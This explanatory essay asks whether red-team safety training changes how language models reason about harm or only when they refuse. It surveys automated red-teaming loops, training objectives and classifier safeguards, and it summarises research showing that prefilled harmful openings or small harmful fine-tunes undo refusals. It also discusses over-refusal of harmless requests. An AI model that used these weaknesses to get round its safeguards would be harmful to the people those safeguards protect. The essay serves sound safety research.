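# Does red-team training change how a language model reasons about harm, or only when it refuses?

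## What is red-team data, and how is it used in training?

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers build one in two main stages. In pretraining, they adjust the model's billions of numerical weights until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. A pretrained model continues whatever text it receives. It can continue instructions for fraud or for baking bread, because the web contains both. The second stage, called post-training or fine-tuning, turns the model into an assistant. This stage includes safety fine-tuning, which trains the model to decline harmful requests and answer harmless ones. A refusal is a response in which the model declines a request for any reason.

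Red-teaming means deliberately probing a model for inputs that produce harmful behaviour. Developers do this to find where safety fine-tuning has failed, and either people or other models can do the probing. The prompts and responses they collect, once labelled, are red-team data. Developers can use the data to test a model and to train it. In training, the model learns from the prompts that produced harmful responses, with safe answers replacing the harmful ones.

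After such training, a model usually refuses many prompts it used to answer, but it is harder to tell what has changed inside it. The training may have changed only the wording of its answers. It may have changed the model's decision rule, meaning the features of a request that cause it to refuse or comply. Or it may have changed the reasons behind that rule, so that the model now refuses because of the harm an answer would do. These possibilities can look exactly alike on the prompts already in the dataset.

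### One finding, from attack to retraining

Suppose a bookshop's assistant is forbidden only to reveal the ending of a detective novel. Spoilers represent harm in this example. When a customer asks directly who the murderer is, the assistant refuses. A red-teamer then asks for a chapter-by-chapter summary for a school report, and the attack succeeds because the assistant writes a summary that covers the last chapter and names the murderer.

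A person, or a second model acting as judge, reads the exchange and labels it a violation, often with just a yes or no. Someone must then supply the answer the assistant should have given, which might be a polite refusal or, better for the customer, a summary that stops before the last chapter. The request and the new answer form a training pair. The developer fine-tunes the model on a batch of these pairs, often mixed with ordinary requests so that the assistant keeps its other skills. The red-teamer then runs the same attack again. If the attack fails, the red-teamer looks for a new one.

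*Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) fully automates this loop. One language model, the attacker, generates a prompt, and the model under attack answers it. A classifier, Llama Guard 2 from Meta in the paper's experiments, estimates the probability that the answer is harmful. Prompts whose answers score above a threshold go into a dataset. At fixed intervals, the program gives the attacked model each of these prompts with an instruction to refuse, and saves the refusal. The model then trains on the prompts and refusals without that instruction. The attacker restarts from its original weights, and the search resumes.

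The model could already refuse when instructed to, and the training makes it refuse these inputs without the instruction. Nobody explains to the model what was wrong with its first answer.

In the bookshop example, too, the model could learn more than one thing from the training pair. It could learn to withhold endings or to refuse any request that contains the phrase "school report", and the retest result would be the same either way.

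### What developers measure

The usual score for a retest is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that draw a harmful answer from the model, as determined by a judge. If 200 attempts to extract an ending produce 30 spoilers, the rate is 15%. Changing the set of attacks or the judge can change the rate considerably.

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so developers also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Over-refusal often happens because a harmless request resembles a harmful one. The bookshop assistant over-refuses if it will not say how many chapters the novel has. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), an account of the company's automated attacker, also cautions that a model can appear safer only because it refuses more or has become less capable.

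The distance between the test prompts and the training prompts also matters. A prompt is out-of-distribution if it differs in kind from the examples used in training. For the bookshop, that might be a request for a crossword in which one answer is the murderer's name. An assistant that had learned to withhold endings should decline to write that clue, while one that had learned to avoid school reports would probably write it. Out-of-distribution prompts can differ in several ways, for example in subject, language or method of attack, and a model may cope with one kind of novelty but fail on another.

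### Three training objectives

Fine-tuning minimises a loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from what the developer wants. Work with red-team data commonly uses three forms of loss.

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest. Let $x$ be a request and $z$ the safe answer written for it, made up of the tokens $z_1, \dots, z_T$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,z)\sim D}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(z_t \mid x, z_{<t})$$

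Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $D$ is the dataset and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over it. $p_\theta(z_t \mid x, z_{<t})$ is the probability the model assigns to the next token of the safe answer, given the request and the tokens before it. A token with a probability of 0.02 adds about 3.9 to the loss, while one with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1. Training therefore raises the probability of the specific words in the supplied answer, and in refusal training much of the change is in the first few words. Yun and colleagues fine-tune the attacked model with this loss.

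Preference training uses two answers to the same request. Its best-known form is direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)\sim D}\;\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{p_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} \;-\; \beta \log\frac{p_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

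The preferred answer is $y^+$ and the rejected one is $y^-$. The reference model $p_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before this training, so each fraction shows how far training has raised or lowered the probability of an answer. The constant $\beta$ controls how far the model may drift from the frozen copy, and $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ maps any number to between 0 and 1. At the start, the model and its copy assign the same probabilities, so the bracket is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. Red-team data suit this method because a successful attack supplies $y^-$ with no extra work. In the bookshop example, $y^-$ is the summary that names the murderer and $y^+$ is the one that stops a chapter early. The loss depends on which summary is better, but not on which sentence made the other one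 worse.

Adversarial training puts the attacker inside the formula:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\left[\;\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\; \ell\big(\theta;\, a(x)\big)\right]$$

Here $a$ is a way of rewording or disguising the request $x$, $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of disguises available to the attacker, and $\ell$ is the loss on the disguised request, for instance the supervised loss for the safe answer. The attacker searches for the disguise on which the model does worst (the inner maximum), and the developer adjusts the weights to do better on it (the outer minimum). Researchers developed this form largely on image classifiers, where $\mathcal{A}$ can be the set of tiny changes to an image's pixels. The set of possible rewordings of a sentence has no such clear limits, so red-teamers can only approximate the maximum, and the model trains against the attacks they happened to find.

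An automated attacker has an objective of its own. In the version that Yun and colleagues use, with the symbols adapted to those above, it is

$$\max_{q}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[h(x,y)\big] \;-\; \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,q_{\text{ref}})$$

The attacker model $q$ produces prompts $x$, the attacked model answers with $y$, and $h(x,y)$ is the classifier's probability that the exchange is harmful. The last term, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises prompts that stray too far from ordinary language. An attacker trained only to maximise harm produces narrow data because it tends to repeat whatever works. Yun and colleagues print three prompts from an earlier method, all close paraphrases of one question about finding somebody's home address. Their remedy is to retrain the attacked model periodically. Once it refuses questions about addresses, those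 questions bring the attacker little reward, so it has to find other kinds of prompts.

None of these formulas has a term for why a request is harmful. The supervised loss uses the probabilities of the words in one answer, and DPO compares two answers. The min-max form changes which requests the model trains on. Even $h$ is a single number for a whole exchange. A reason can enter training only through the text that developers use as $z$ or $y^+$.

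### From crowdworkers to automated loops

The practice took its modern form in 2022, at first with people as attackers. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic had crowdworkers attack models of several sizes, and published nearly 39,000 of the resulting conversations. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant*, by Bai and colleagues, also at Anthropic, described that year how such conversations could be used in training. Workers tried to provoke the model, saw two candidate answers at each turn, and picked the more harmful one. Their choices were used to train a preference model, which scores answers. The assistant was then trained on those scores by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different answers and shifts towards the ones that score well.

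Human attackers are slow and expensive, and each tends to reuse familiar tricks. Perez and colleagues, also in 2022, used a language model to generate the attacks and a safety classifier to grade the results. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), from OpenAI, extended automated attacks to prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in material the model reads, such as the output of a tool. Earlier automated methods had struggled with prompt injection because attackers' goals vary too much for a single grader to cover.

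GPT‑Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, is a descendant of that work. OpenAI trained it and a population of defender models at the same time, against each other. GPT‑Red earns a reward for causing a valid failure, and the defenders earn one for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. On a copy of an earlier prompt-injection contest, with GPT‑5.1 as the target, OpenAI found that GPT‑Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and human red-teamers in 13%. OpenAI then used GPT‑Red's attacks to train GPT‑5.6. This is the min-max game in practice, but applied to prompt injection rather than harmful requests. A model that encounters a planted instruction should usually ignore it and continue the user's task, so it can succeed without refusing.

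*ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a current example of the loop for harmful requests, and it automates even the choice of training method. In each round, three red-teaming programs first attack the current model with requests drawn from WildJailbreak, a public collection, and the framework keeps only the exchanges that count as unsafe. Second, short training runs pair each source of attacks with each candidate training method. An AI research agent, GPT‑4o, guides which recipes are proposed, and the framework selects those that most reduce the attack success rate on held-out requests. Third, the selected recipes get full-scale training. The agent adjusts the mixture of new attack examples, replayed examples from earlier safety training and general tasks, along with settings such as the learning rate.

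An updated model must then have a lower attack success rate than its predecessor. Its rates of answering harmless requests and following instructions must also be no more than a small tolerance below those of the original model, from before the first round. Comparing with the original model keeps small losses from adding up over several rounds. The best model that meets these conditions becomes the next target, and if none does, the loop ends. Zheng and colleagues trained four models this way. For each, the loop ended after one to three accepted rounds, and attack success rates fell even for methods kept out of training.

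The training methods in ReSI's pool differ in how much information about harm they give the model. One pairs each harmful request with a harmless one of similar form, so that form alone doesn't show whether to refuse. Another uses reinforcement learning and rewards an answer to a harmless request only if it is both safe and fully compliant, so refusing harmless requests earns no reward. SInternal goes further by training the model to produce an expert's critique of the model's own answer against a set of safety rules, followed by the expert's verdict. It still uses the ordinary supervised loss, but the target text now includes an explanation, and a model can learn to write explanations without relying on them when it decides whether to refuse.

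### Refusal by the model and blocking by a classifier

A deployed product may decline a request even if the model does not refuse it. Developers often add classifiers, which are separate systems that inspect requests and answers and can block them. They can respond to a red-team finding by changing the model, the classifiers, or both. When automated red-teaming found a new class of prompt injections against the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI shipped a newly trained model and stronger surrounding safeguards in the same update. A user would see that the attack had stopped working, but not which change had stopped it.

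Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two products with identical weights but different safeguards. Fable 5.1 is open to the public and has additional safeguards that block high-risk tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of them for vetted users. This allows an unusually clean comparison, because the weights cannot be the reason Fable blocks a request that Mythos answers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the November release keeps this arrangement.

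For cybersecurity, the blocking has two steps. A probe, a detector that reads the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text), screens all traffic and passes on whatever looks related to the subject. A separate language model then checks that traffic, and its result and the probe's together determine whether the conversation is blocked. On most interfaces, the flagged request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 therefore performs nearly identically to Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. A tester can't use those answers as evidence of Fable 5.1's own decisions, because Opus 4.8 wrote them.

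Developers also use red-team data to build these outer systems. Anthropic trained its cyber classifiers on violating exchanges, then repeatedly added attacks from its own automated red-teamers. Red-team findings used this way can stop an attack without changing the main model's weights.

Over-refusal can also come from outside the model. Claude Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, launched with almost all biology questions blocked and sent to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company rewrote the rules for what the biology classifier should catch, retrained the classifier, and cut these diversions by about 85% in its tests. Fable 5 would have seemed suddenly more willing to help someone asking about lab results, but the change Anthropic describes was to the classifier.

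Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with the outer classifiers switched off, across 16 policy areas and seven languages. With no other instructions, the model gave a harmless response to 94.67% of harmful requests and refused none of the harmless ones. With the Claude.ai website's system prompt, the standing instructions that precede each conversation, it gave a harmless response to 99.53% of harmful requests and refused 0.34% of harmless ones. The weights were the same in both tests, so some of what looks like trained caution can come from the system prompt. The harmless response rate also differs from the refusal rate, because Anthropic's deliberately strict grading flagged many answers that opened with a refusal but went on to give specific details. In one test, for example, the model declined to name a drug dose for injection, then gave specific details on how to inject more safely.

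## How can a change in reasoning be told apart from a change in responses?

Safety fine-tuning may change the wording of a model's answers, its decision rule or the reasons behind that rule. A reason also applies to cases that the rule doesn't cover. If the bookshop's assistant has learned only a rule against giving away endings, it may still reveal a twist that comes halfway through a book. If it withholds endings because knowing what happens would spoil the book for someone who hasn't read it, it should withhold the twist too.

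Here, a model reasons about harm if the facts that make a request harmful influence what it does, and if it can weigh those facts against other considerations. This definition doesn't depend on whether a model has beliefs or values. In *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, Millière (2025) argues that current training doesn't produce this kind of reasoning. In Millière's account, fine-tuning gives a model separate dispositions to be helpful and to avoid harm. When the two conflict, the model follows whichever one the wording of the prompt activates more strongly, whereas a person could consider which matters more in the circumstances.

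A fourth possibility is that a model recognises harm but acts no differently as a result. The assistant might agree, if asked, that a summary gives away the ending, and write the summary anyway. A model can also see good grounds for helping and still refuse. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) asked 18 model configurations for help in getting round rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed without authority, such as a housing policy that discriminates against families. The models gave no usable help in 75.4% of cases, yet they discussed whether the rule deserved obedience in 57.5% of all cases and in more than half of the refusals.

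These figures probably overstate the gap. The language model that judged the answers marked them as discussing the rule more often than human reviewers did. A model can also judge a rule unjust but decline for another reason, such as legal danger to the user. And the fairness of the rule did affect the responses, since models helped in 24.6% of these cases but in only 4.2% of cases where the rule was fair. Still, *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), a study of 13 models, found a similar mismatch in some of them, with justifications that ranked high on a scale of moral development and chosen actions that ranked low.

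### Two rules that fit the same data

A developer can't identify a model's decision rule from training results alone, as an invented training set shows. The set has 1,000 harmful prompts, all of which ask for an ending, and 1,000 harmless ones. The word "murderer" occurs in 980 of the harmful prompts and 20 of the harmless ones. In one harmless prompt, a customer asks whether a novel about a murderer would suit a twelve-year-old. "Murderer" is a trigger cue, a word or phrase with alarming connotations that can set off a refusal by itself.

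A model could learn a cue rule, which refuses any prompt containing the word, or an intent rule, which refuses any prompt that seeks the ending. The intent rule gets everything right. The cue rule gets 980 prompts right in each half, and so scores

$$\frac{980 + 980}{2{,}000} = 98\%$$

The two rules give different answers on only 40 prompts, the 20 harmful ones without the word and the 20 harmless ones with it. The other 1,960 don't show which rule the model has learned. Fine-tuning works through data in small batches, and about half of random batches of 32 contain none of the 40 ($0.98^{32} \approx 0.52$). Testing on fresh prompts of the same kind is also a weak check. On 100 of them, a model using the cue rule makes two mistakes on average, and about 13% of the time it makes none. A model could even get a perfect training score with the wrong rule, by following the cue and memorising the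 40 exceptions.

Now a tester rewords the harmful prompts so that only 10% keep the word. One customer, for instance, asks which character to dress as for a party if she wants to come as the guilty one. The tester also adds the word to every harmless prompt, without changing what the customer wants.

| Prompts | Refusals under the cue rule | Refusals under the intent rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 harmful, original wording | 980 | 1,000 |
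| 1,000 harmless, original wording | 20 | 0 |
| 1,000 harmful, reworded | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 harmless, cue added | 1,000 | 0 |

The rules were two percentage points apart on the original data but are 90 points apart on the reworded harmful prompts. A real model may well fall between them. If it refused 550 of the reworded prompts, it might be applying the intent rule to half of them and the cue rule to the other half (500 refusals plus 50), or it might be following a third rule that also produces 550 refusals.

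A model trained on this set won't necessarily learn the cue, because a small share of the fine-tuning data can greatly change a model's behaviour. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in an invented world where a model picks ships for trade routes and can follow either of two motives, making a profit or obeying a charter of rules. The researchers trained a model on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who obey the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both motives pick the same ship. In test cases where the motives conflict, the model followed the charter 90% of the time, while a model that had read about profit-seeking dispatchers and then received the same fine-tuning data chose profit 92% of the time. When the researchers repeated the charter model's fine-tuning with 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%)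 replaced by ones in which only profit explains the right answer, it followed the charter in only 13% of the test cases.

So 40 telling examples in 2,000 might be enough to teach the intent rule, but the effect also depends on what the model tends to learn in the first place. When Baines and colleagues reversed the experiment, with 2% of examples favouring the charter, the profit-minded model's rate fell less, from 92% to 46%.

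The two charter-trained models also took ordinary chat tests. They knew the charter about equally well and endorsed it over profit at about the same rate. A tester who only chatted with them would have missed the 77-percentage-point difference in how they acted.

### Six tests and their blind spots

One of the two tests in the table keeps the intent of a request and changes the words. If refusals drop, the model was relying on something in the old wording. The drop alone doesn't identify that feature, which may have nothing to do with harm. For example, in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' moral judgements shifted when the labels on two options changed from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". If refusals stay steady, the model may still be relying on wording, because a set of paraphrases can share a cue that the tester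 hasn't noticed.

The second test keeps the alarming words but makes the intent harmless. A refusal is good evidence of a cue rule, or at least of a rule that gives the cue too much weight. A helpful answer is weaker evidence, because a model that helps everybody also passes. In tests by Pattison and colleagues, Grok-4 helped with 58% of requests to get round a bad rule, the highest rate of any model they tested, but also with a third of requests to get round a fair one. Testers therefore need prompts with harmful intent as well as harmless ones, and a model that tracks intent should do well on both.

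The third test checks whether a model can recover partway through a bad answer. The tester supplies the opening, such as the first line of a summary that will reveal the ending of a murder mystery, and lets the model continue. If the model stops before naming the murderer, something beyond its usual opening words is restraining it. If it carries on, the safety training may have affected only those opening words. However, models also have a strong tendency to continue text the way it began, which could make a model carry on even when it has a reason to stop. Recovery can also become a stock response if developers train the model on enough examples of it.

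The fourth way is to measure what happens inside the model. Researchers record its activations and look for a pattern that tracks harm or one that tracks refusal. Work that Pattison and colleagues cite found separate internal representations for the two, which the fourth possibility above would require. But finding information about harm in the activations doesn't show that the model uses it. To show that, researchers have to alter the activations and see whether the answer changes. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), who surveyed 373 studies on evaluation and safety in *EvalSafetyGap*, accept that such interventions give causal evidence about refusal in the models tested, but warn against assuming the same mechanism in every model.

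In a fifth test, the model judges whether an answer, its own or another model's, is safe. If a model answers a harmful request and then correctly marks its own answer as harmful, it has the knowledge it needed but did not act on it. A correct verdict shows only that the knowledge is available when asked for, much as the chat tests showed that both of Baines and colleagues' models knew the charter. The verdict may also be poor evidence of knowledge, because language models are uneven judges. Ulurmak and Kurban list biases towards longer answers, certain formatting and the judge's own style, any of which could affect how a model scores a short refusal against a long, well-organised answer.

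This weakness also matters for the other tests, because many of them use a language model as the judge of what counts as a refusal or a harmful answer. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) distinguish a judge's reliability (whether it gives the same score each time) from its validity (whether the score measures what it is supposed to). Researchers usually argue for validity by showing that the judge agrees with human raters. Chehbouni and colleagues argue that this agreement may prove little, because the raters often worked from vague or inconsistent instructions. In the bookshop, a judge and a human rater could agree perfectly by counting every apology as safe, and both would miss the apologies that go on to name the murderer.

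The last test, transfer to unlike situations, bears most directly on a model's reasons. For the bookshop, the halfway twist is one such test. Baines and colleagues ran a version with their seven-clause charter, fine-tuning models on examples of five clauses and testing them on the other two. A model trained on documents about the whole charter and one trained on unrelated text both followed the five practised clauses almost perfectly. But on the other two clauses, in the larger of two model families, the first model complied 53% of the time and the second 19%.

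Transfer results depend on how the tester presents the new case. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) object that most tests of moral competence use ready-made scenarios with the relevant features already highlighted. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview from the same research group, reports that models outperformed non-expert people on standard scenarios, but that several did worse than people on new ones where the relevant facts were mixed with irrelevant details. A model can also fail on a new case because it lacks the necessary knowledge. For example, an assistant that has learned to avoid spoilers still can't tell which scene is the twist in a novel it has never encountered. A model can also succeed because the supposedly new case was in its training data.

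None of the six tests can show a change unless the tester also runs it on the model from before safety training. A pretrained model has been trained on a great deal of text about crime, medicine and cruelty, and may already represent harm quite well. If so, good results after safety training could come from pretraining, and fine-tuning may have added little more than a habit of refusing. A single failure also doesn't prove that a model can't deliberate, since people who can deliberate fall for manipulation too. Millière acknowledges this, but argues that people resist it better than language models do.

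### The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) give the best-known statement of the view that fine-tuning adds little. Their Superficial Alignment Hypothesis holds that "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment teaches the model which style or format to use with people. They fine-tuned a pretrained model with 65 billion parameters on only 1,000 examples. Human raters found the resulting model's answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons.

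Only 13 of the 1,000 examples concerned harmful or toxic requests, but the model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, including 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It did worse when the malice was implicit. In one prompt, a user complained about a neighbour's barking dog and asked what to slip into its food without anyone noticing, and the model suggested a drug. Thirteen examples could hardly have taught the model what harm is, so most of what it used to recognise harm must have come from pretraining. The failures would fit a model that looks for openly malicious requests, but ten malicious prompts are too few to rule out other explanations.

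"Superficial" is also a vague word. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, point out that the early studies showed only that superficial methods can align a model to some degree, and left open how much of alignment is superficial. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, offer a definition in terms of program length:

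$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\,\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\,\}$$

Here $T$ is a task, $\delta$ is the score to reach, $\theta$ is the pretrained model's weights, and $P_\theta$ is a program that can use those weights. The complexity $C$ is the length of the shortest program that reaches the score. Under these definitions, the hypothesis is that many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one once the model is available. Vergara-Browne and colleagues raised one pretrained model's accuracy on school mathematics from below 30% to 72% with a program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes.

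They tested mathematics, translation and instruction following, but not refusals. Under their definition, the hypothesis settles little about refusals, because a few hundred bytes could hold either a list of alarming words or an instruction to refuse whatever the model already represents as harmful. The instruction would be a real change in the decision rule, though it would add no new knowledge. Both changes are small, but they would give opposite results on the reworded prompts in the table.

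Ulurmak and Kurban assess a closely related idea they call the shallow alignment hypothesis, which holds that some post-training changes refusals and other visible behaviour more readily than it changes the model's broader knowledge and reasoning. They find evidence compatible with this in selected models and settings, but they do not think it establishes that post-training affects only style, or that the circuits behind a model's core reasoning are "universally unchanged". Their caution is sensible, because most of the studies behind the idea examined particular models under particular attacks, and failing to find a change in reasoning is weak evidence that there was none.

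### Is a good enough disposition the same thing as reasoning?

One could object that the distinction between reasoning and responses is pointless. Suppose a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones in any wording, even on subjects its developers never considered, and adjusts correctly whenever someone changes a relevant fact. It is hard to say what this model would lack. On this view, a sufficiently general disposition to respond well is the same thing as good reasoning.

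There is a decent argument for the view. No model can store a separate answer to every possible request, so it must work out its answers from features of the request. If the answers stay right across every kind of request, those features are almost certainly the ones that bear on harm. The cue rule fails on reworded prompts because it relies on a feature that only tends to accompany harm.

The natural counterexample is an imitator. Kilov and colleagues note that predicting the answers people give in mathematics is not the same as mathematical competence. They think it is the same mistake to test moral competence by scoring a model on how well it predicts people's moral verdicts. But an imitator also copies people's errors, so it would answer differently from a mathematician on problems that most people get wrong. The difference in reasoning would then also be a difference in disposition,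 and a broad enough test would find it.

The objection therefore seems right about the imagined model. But a high score on a safety test may still not be evidence of reasoning, because any test samples only a small part of a disposition. The two charter-trained models behaved much the same in conversation but very differently when they had to choose a ship. Developers want to know a model's reasons mainly to predict how it will answer requests nobody has tried. A few results from dissimilar situations, or an intervention that shows what caused a refusal, can be more useful for this than another thousand prompts like those in the training set.

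## Why does refusal training mostly change the first words of an answer?

To write each token of an answer, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text as input. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a request $x$ is therefore a product:

$$p_\theta(y\mid x) = p_\theta(y_1\mid x)\; p_\theta(y_2\mid x,y_1)\;\cdots\; p_\theta(y_T\mid x,y_{<T})$$

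The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it, so making one word unlikely makes the whole answer unlikely. Suppose the bookshop's assistant, when asked for a forbidden summary, starts it with the word "Chapter" half the time. If training cuts this to one time in a thousand and changes nothing else, any summary that starts with "Chapter" becomes 500 times less likely. But if the model does start with that word, it will write the rest as it did before training.

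Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that current safety training mainly changes a model's probabilities for the first few words of its answer. They call this shallow safety alignment.

### Comparing two models word by word

Qi and colleagues studied two small models with public weights, Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B. Each has a base version, which has had only pretraining, and an aligned version, which has also had safety fine-tuning. The researchers used a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo without working safeguards to write harmful answers to 330 harmful instructions from a test set called HEx-PHI. At each position in an answer, they gave both versions of each model the instruction and the answer up to that point, then compared the two versions' predictions for the next token.

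Their measure of the difference was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{v} p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

Here $p(v)$ is the aligned model's probability for token $v$, and $q(v)$ is the base model's. The divergence is zero if both models give every token the same probability. Suppose only two next words are possible, "Sorry" and "Chapter". If the aligned model gives them 95% and 5% and the base model gives them 10% and 90%, the divergence is about 2.0. If, later in the answer, the aligned model gives the two possible words 60% and 40% and the base model gives them 55% and 45%, the divergence is about 0.005.

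In both model families, the aligned model's predictions diverged from the base model's much more over the first few tokens of a harmful answer than over later ones, where the two models predicted similar words. The aligned models also did badly on the recovery test, in which the tester supplies the opening of a harmful answer. As that opening grew longer, the share of harmful answers rose from near zero to more than 50%.

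Qi and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, by starting the base models' answers with a refusal. Aligned Llama began its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of the harmful requests, and aligned Gemma began with "I am unable" for 96.7%. Base Llama gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests without a set opening, but to only 2.1% when its answers had to begin "I apologize, but I cannot". The same opening cut base Gemma's rate from 85.4% to 1.0%, which is lower than aligned Gemma's 2.1% without a set opening. When the opening was only "I apologize", the rate was about 14% for both base models.

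The base models had no safety training, but their pretraining data included a great deal of text in which people decline to do things. In that text, people who say "I cannot" rarely go on to do what they were asked. Fine-tuning can therefore make a model look safe just by training it to begin its answer with a refusal.

Some of the fall in divergence may be unrelated to safety. Earlier research that Qi and colleagues cite found that differences between base and fine-tuned models also fade as answers on ordinary subjects go on, perhaps because a long stretch of text limits what can sensibly come next. But Qi and colleagues also tested the role of the first words directly. Fine-tuning an aligned Llama model on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9%. When they added a penalty that kept the probabilities of the first five tokens close to their original values,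 and left later tokens much freer to change, the same examples raised the rate to only 4.6%. Most of the model's refusal behaviour seemed to depend on those five positions.

### Training a model to recover

Qi and colleagues argue that refusal training mostly changes the first words of an answer because the training data rarely includes answers that start out harmful and then refuse. People who write example answers for supervised fine-tuning don't naturally write them that way. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own answers. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so there are few chances to correct one with a low score.

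To supply the missing examples, they collected 256 harmful requests, mostly from the red-team data that Ganguli and colleagues published in 2022, and paired each with a refusal and a harmful answer. Half the time, the model trained on the request and the refusal in the usual way. The other half, its input also included the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer, and it had to continue with the refusal. In the bookshop, such an example might read, "In the last chapter, the detective realises that I'm sorry, but I can't give away the ending." Ordinary instructions made up four-fifths of each training batch, to preserve the model's other skills.

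This training cut aligned Llama's rate of harmful answers from 42.1% to 2.8% when Qi and colleagues supplied five tokens of a harmful answer, and from 57.0% to 4.5% when they supplied 40. Its divergence from the base model now stayed high well into harmful answers. The model also resisted attacks that don't change the answer's opening, though less completely. For attacks that add optimised text to the request, the success rate on HEx-PHI fell from 36.5% to 18.4%. The model's score on a general test of helpfulness fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

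### Why later words may teach the model little

A typical refusal in the training data may be hundreds of tokens long. The supervised loss includes every token, but the later ones seem to change the model very little. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, propose that this is because the base model can already continue a refusal once it has started.

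Training adjusts a model's weights by following the gradient, which measures how the loss responds to a small change in each weight. A word that the model already predicts with near certainty produces almost no gradient. Lyu and colleagues turn this observation into a theorem, using a property they call autoregressive consistency, the tendency of a model to carry on in the direction its text has already taken. A base model has this property on a set of answers if, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a position $t_c$ after which it gives each actual next token a probability above $1-\varepsilon$:

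$$p_{\text{base}}(y_{t+1}\mid x,\,y_{\le t}) > 1-\varepsilon \qquad \text{for all } t > t_c$$

Lyu and colleagues assume that this holds for the refusals and harmful answers used in safety training. The assumption matters only if $t_c$ comes early in the answer, because any model satisfies the condition if $t_c$ lies beyond the last word.

The next step concerns how a model produces probabilities. It first computes a score $s_i$ for each token, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities, $p_i = e^{s_i}/\sum_j e^{s_j}$. Let $A$ be the matrix that records how much each probability changes when each score changes. Its entries are $p_i(1-p_i)$ on the diagonal and $-p_i p_j$ elsewhere. If one token has nearly all the probability, every entry is close to zero. The overall size of the matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, therefore has a limit:

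$$\|A\|_F^2 \;\le\; 1-\sum_i p_i^2 \;\le\; 1-(1-\varepsilon)^2 \;<\; 2\varepsilon$$

The scores themselves depend on the weights. If $C$ is an upper limit on how strongly they respond to changes in the weights, the chain rule gives a limit for the probabilities after position $t_c$:

$$\|\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,\,y_{\le t})\|_F \;<\; C\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, where the model is at least 99% sure of each later word, the limit is about $0.14C$. The gradients of the supervised loss and of DPO are both built from such terms, so each later word contributes little. One small training step therefore barely changes the predictions for later words. The model is still consistent, with a slightly larger $\varepsilon$, so the same argument applies to the next step. Lyu and colleagues conclude that over a fixed number of small enough steps, the model's later predictions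 stay close to those of the base model. They assume that training succeeds on the early words.

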